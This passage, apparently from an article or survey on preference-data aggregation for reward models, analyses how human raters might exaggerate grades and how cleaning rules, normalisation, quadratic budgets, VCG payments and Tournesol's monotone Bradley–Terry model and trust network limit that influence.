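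Nvidia designed its cleaning rules for HelpSteer2 to remove noise, but they also remove the reward for exaggerating when a pair has three annotators. If two annotators favour x and the third favours y, the grades are either more than two points apart or average about zero, and the rules drop the pair from training in either case. The third annotator can therefore keep the pair out of the data but can't reverse the preference, and she gains nothing by reporting −3 instead of −1.

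Wojtowicz and colleagues study another strategyproof method, which answers each question as a randomly chosen labeler would. A labeler gains nothing by exaggerating, because only the direction of her preference counts. When the true grades are +1, +1 and −3, the method still picks x two-thirds of the time, even though the grades sum to −1. Wojtowicz and colleagues also prove that it can lose a share of the possible benefit arbitrarily close to 100%.

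The loss was limited in four real datasets on kidney allocation, food donation, trolley problems and AI answers. In the kidney and food data, people's preferences mostly agreed in direction but differed in strength. But Wojtowicz and colleagues estimated strength from how consistently each person chose, so the true loss would be larger if a minority cared far more than its choices showed.

### Scales, normalisation and budgets

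A bounded scale limits how much a rater can exaggerate. On a scale from −3 to +3, a rater whose true preference is +1 can report +3 and cancel out three opponents who each report −1. On a scale from −10 to +10, she can cancel out ten. A shorter scale is therefore safer, and six grades keep most of the information in a normally distributed margin. Stated payments have no upper limit unless the developer sets one.

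Per-rater normalisation rescales each person's grades to a common typical size, which removes exaggeration that is the same on every pair. If a rater triples all her grades, dividing them by their root mean square gives the same numbers as before. Dividing by her largest grade doesn't work as well, because she can still report the maximum on every pair.

Normalisation is much weaker against a rater who exaggerates selectively. Suppose her true grade has size 1 on every pair, but she reports 3 on the one that matters most to her. If she grades four pairs, the 3 becomes 1.73 after normalisation, which isn't enough to outweigh two opponents at +1. If she grades 100 pairs, it becomes 2.89 and the result flips, while her influence on each of the other 99 pairs falls by only 4%.

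If the third rater truly cares three times as much as the others about everything, normalisation shrinks her −3 to −1, so she loses the vote she should have won.

A fixed budget makes a rater give up influence on one pair to gain it on another, but she can still gain by exaggerating. Suppose her preferences on three pairs have strengths 3, 1 and 1, and she has five points to divide among them. If a point is equally likely to change the result on any pair, she does best to put all five on the first, which exaggerates how much stronger that preference is than the other two.

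Quadratic voting corrects this by deducting the square of the number of votes cast on each pair from the rater's credits. With 11 credits, she does best by voting in proportion to her preferences, which have strengths 3, 1 and 1. Casting 3, 1 and 1 votes uses 9 + 1 + 1 = 11 credits. Weighting those votes by the strength of her preferences gives a total of 11. Putting all her credits on the first pair would give her only about 3.3 votes and a weighted total of about 9.9.

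Dividing grades by their root mean square has the same effect, because it fixes the sum of their squares. Both methods encourage honesty only if the rater thinks every pair is equally likely to be close. If she knows that one pair is contested and the others are settled, she gains most by putting her whole budget on the contested one. A quadratic budget also gives every rater the same total influence, however strongly they feel. Annotators usually see one pair at a time, so they would have to decide how much of the budget to use before seeing the remaining pairs.

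### Charging for influence

Charging raters money can deter an exaggerated −3 while still allowing an honest one. Suppose the grades are in dollars, and a rater who changes the result must pay the amount that the others lose. The first two raters each value x $1 more than y. If the third values y only $1 more than x but reports $3, she changes the result to y and pays $2 for something worth $1 to her. If y really is worth $3 more to her, paying $2 is worthwhile.

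This is the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes proposals to use versions of it when fine-tuning language models. The mechanism fails if raters collude. If two raters both report $100 for y, y wins and neither rater pays anything, because neither report changes the result alone. Kleine Buening and colleagues add that payments are often impractical.

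The survey also covers schemes that pay people according to how their answers relate to other people's. In the simplest version, two raters earn a bonus if they agree. This discourages careless exaggeration, but it also encourages a rater with a strong, unusual preference to hide it. A bonus of a few cents also won't deter someone who stands to gain much more from changing the model.

### Tournesol's defences

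Tournesol is a website where volunteers compare YouTube videos and say which they would recommend more widely, on a 21-point scale from −10 to +10. Its users have a reason to exaggerate because their grades affect which videos the site recommends.

The site turns each user's grades into scores with a generalised Bradley–Terry model, described by Fageot, Farhadkhani and colleagues, in *Generalized Bradley-Terry Models for Score Estimation from Paired Comparisons*. After dividing the grades by 10, so that r runs from −1 to 1, the probability of grade r is proportional to

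f(r) × exp(r × gap)

Here f describes how often each grade occurs between two equally good videos, and Tournesol assumes that all grades are equally likely in that case. If only −1 and 1 are possible, the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry, apart from the scale. Unlike in Xu and colleagues' model, larger gaps in quality make larger wins more common, so the size of a grade matters.

Fageot and colleagues prove that the model is monotone, meaning that a video's score rises if a user changes a grade to favour it more. A user therefore can't hurt a video by revising a grade in its favour, but can always raise its score by exaggerating. Fageot and colleagues note that this gives competitors a reason to win by as much as possible.

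Even under monotonicity, a new win can shrink the winner's lead. Suppose a user's other comparisons put one video so far ahead of another that the model predicts a grade of 7. If she honestly reports a 5, the lead shrinks. She would help her favourite more by reporting 10 or by skipping the pair.

Fageot and colleagues also limit the effect of any one comparison. Adding, removing or changing it can move the whole set of scores by a distance of at most

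4√2 × r_max × σ²

where r_max is the largest possible grade and σ² is the variance that the model expects among scores before it sees any data. There is no such limit if grades are unbounded, as they are in a linear margin model with normal noise.

The guarantee is loose at Tournesol's settings. *Solidago* (Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues, 2022) gives a value that corresponds to σ² = 50, so the limit is about 283. If a user has compared only two videos and gives one the top grade, the scores end up at 5 and −5, a movement of about 7. Exaggeration still has a large effect within that limit, since a grade of 10 puts the two videos 10 apart when an honest 5 would put them only 1.7 apart.

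The limit also applies per comparison, not per person, so someone who submits hundreds of comparisons could have far more influence. Tournesol addresses this by fitting a separate model for each user. It adjusts the users' scores to a common scale, using up to 100 of the most active trusted users as a reference, which should remove much of any uniform exaggeration. It then combines the scores with methods designed to limit how far one user can move the result.

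A person could still open many accounts. Tournesol gives trust to users with email addresses from organisations that don't hand them out freely, and to people whom trusted users vouch for. Nobody's trust can exceed 1, and one user's vouches can add at most four times her own trust to the rest of the network. On a video whose raters have a total trust of 20, all the untrusted accounts together get at most 4 units of voting weight, however many there are. These rules limit the influence of fake accounts but can't stop a group of real, trusted people from exaggerating together.

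Reward models for language models lack even the monotonicity guarantee, because they score answers from shared features. *Generalizing while preserving monotonicity in comparison-based preference learning models* (Fageot, Blanchard and colleagues, 2025) explains the problem using a model that multiplies a feature by a learned weight. Suppose answer a has 1 unit of the feature, b has 2, and the weight is 1. A user who says that a is better than b pushes the weight down, perhaps to 0.4. Then a's score falls from 1 to 0.4, and an unrelated answer that scores 0.5 overtakes it.

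They worry that such surprises will encourage people to report tactically instead of honestly. But the unpredictability also makes tactical reporting harder, since a rater who exaggerates can't be sure that her favourite will benefit. They prove that some simpler models can score new items and stay monotone, for example one in which each video's score combines its channel's score with a score of its own.

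### Who has a reason to exaggerate?

Paid annotators probably have the weakest motive to exaggerate. They may never use the model they help to train, and their income depends on finishing tasks and passing quality checks, so they have more reason to save effort than to steer the result. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* warns that labelers may also be ideologically motivated. An annotator who doesn't care about a model's formatting could still care about its answers to political or moral questions.

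Volunteers and ordinary users care more about the outcome, and a developer knows less about them. *Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes showing users answers from two models, one known to be better, and giving less weight to users who often prefer the weaker model's answers. This should catch careless users, but it would miss someone who answers honestly on most topics and misreports on the one she wants to influence. It also checks only which answer a user picks, so it can't detect an exaggerated grade.

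Interested parties have the strongest motive to exaggerate. A company might want a chatbot to recommend its products, and a political group might want it to favour a policy. They can also organise many raters, which makes a majority vote or a median less effective, because both rely on most raters being honest.

The theorems show that labelers could gain by exaggerating, but neither Kleine Buening and colleagues nor Wojtowicz and colleagues observed a labeler trying it. The closest real case that Hoang and colleagues mention is Community Notes, where users of Twitter, now X, vote on which explanatory notes to show beneath posts. They cite claims that disinformation groups infiltrated it and coordinated their votes. If those claims are right, organised groups will try to manipulate a rating system that affects what people see. But the claims are about coordinated voting, not exaggerated grades,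 and coordinated voting would also be a problem with win–loss data.

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* says that annotators become strategic once they understand how a system combines their answers. A developer could test this by having raters grade the same pairs, after telling half of them that the average grade will decide which model they get to use and the other half that a majority vote will decide. If the first half used the ends of the scale much more often, the difference would measure how much people exaggerate when doing so gives them more influence.
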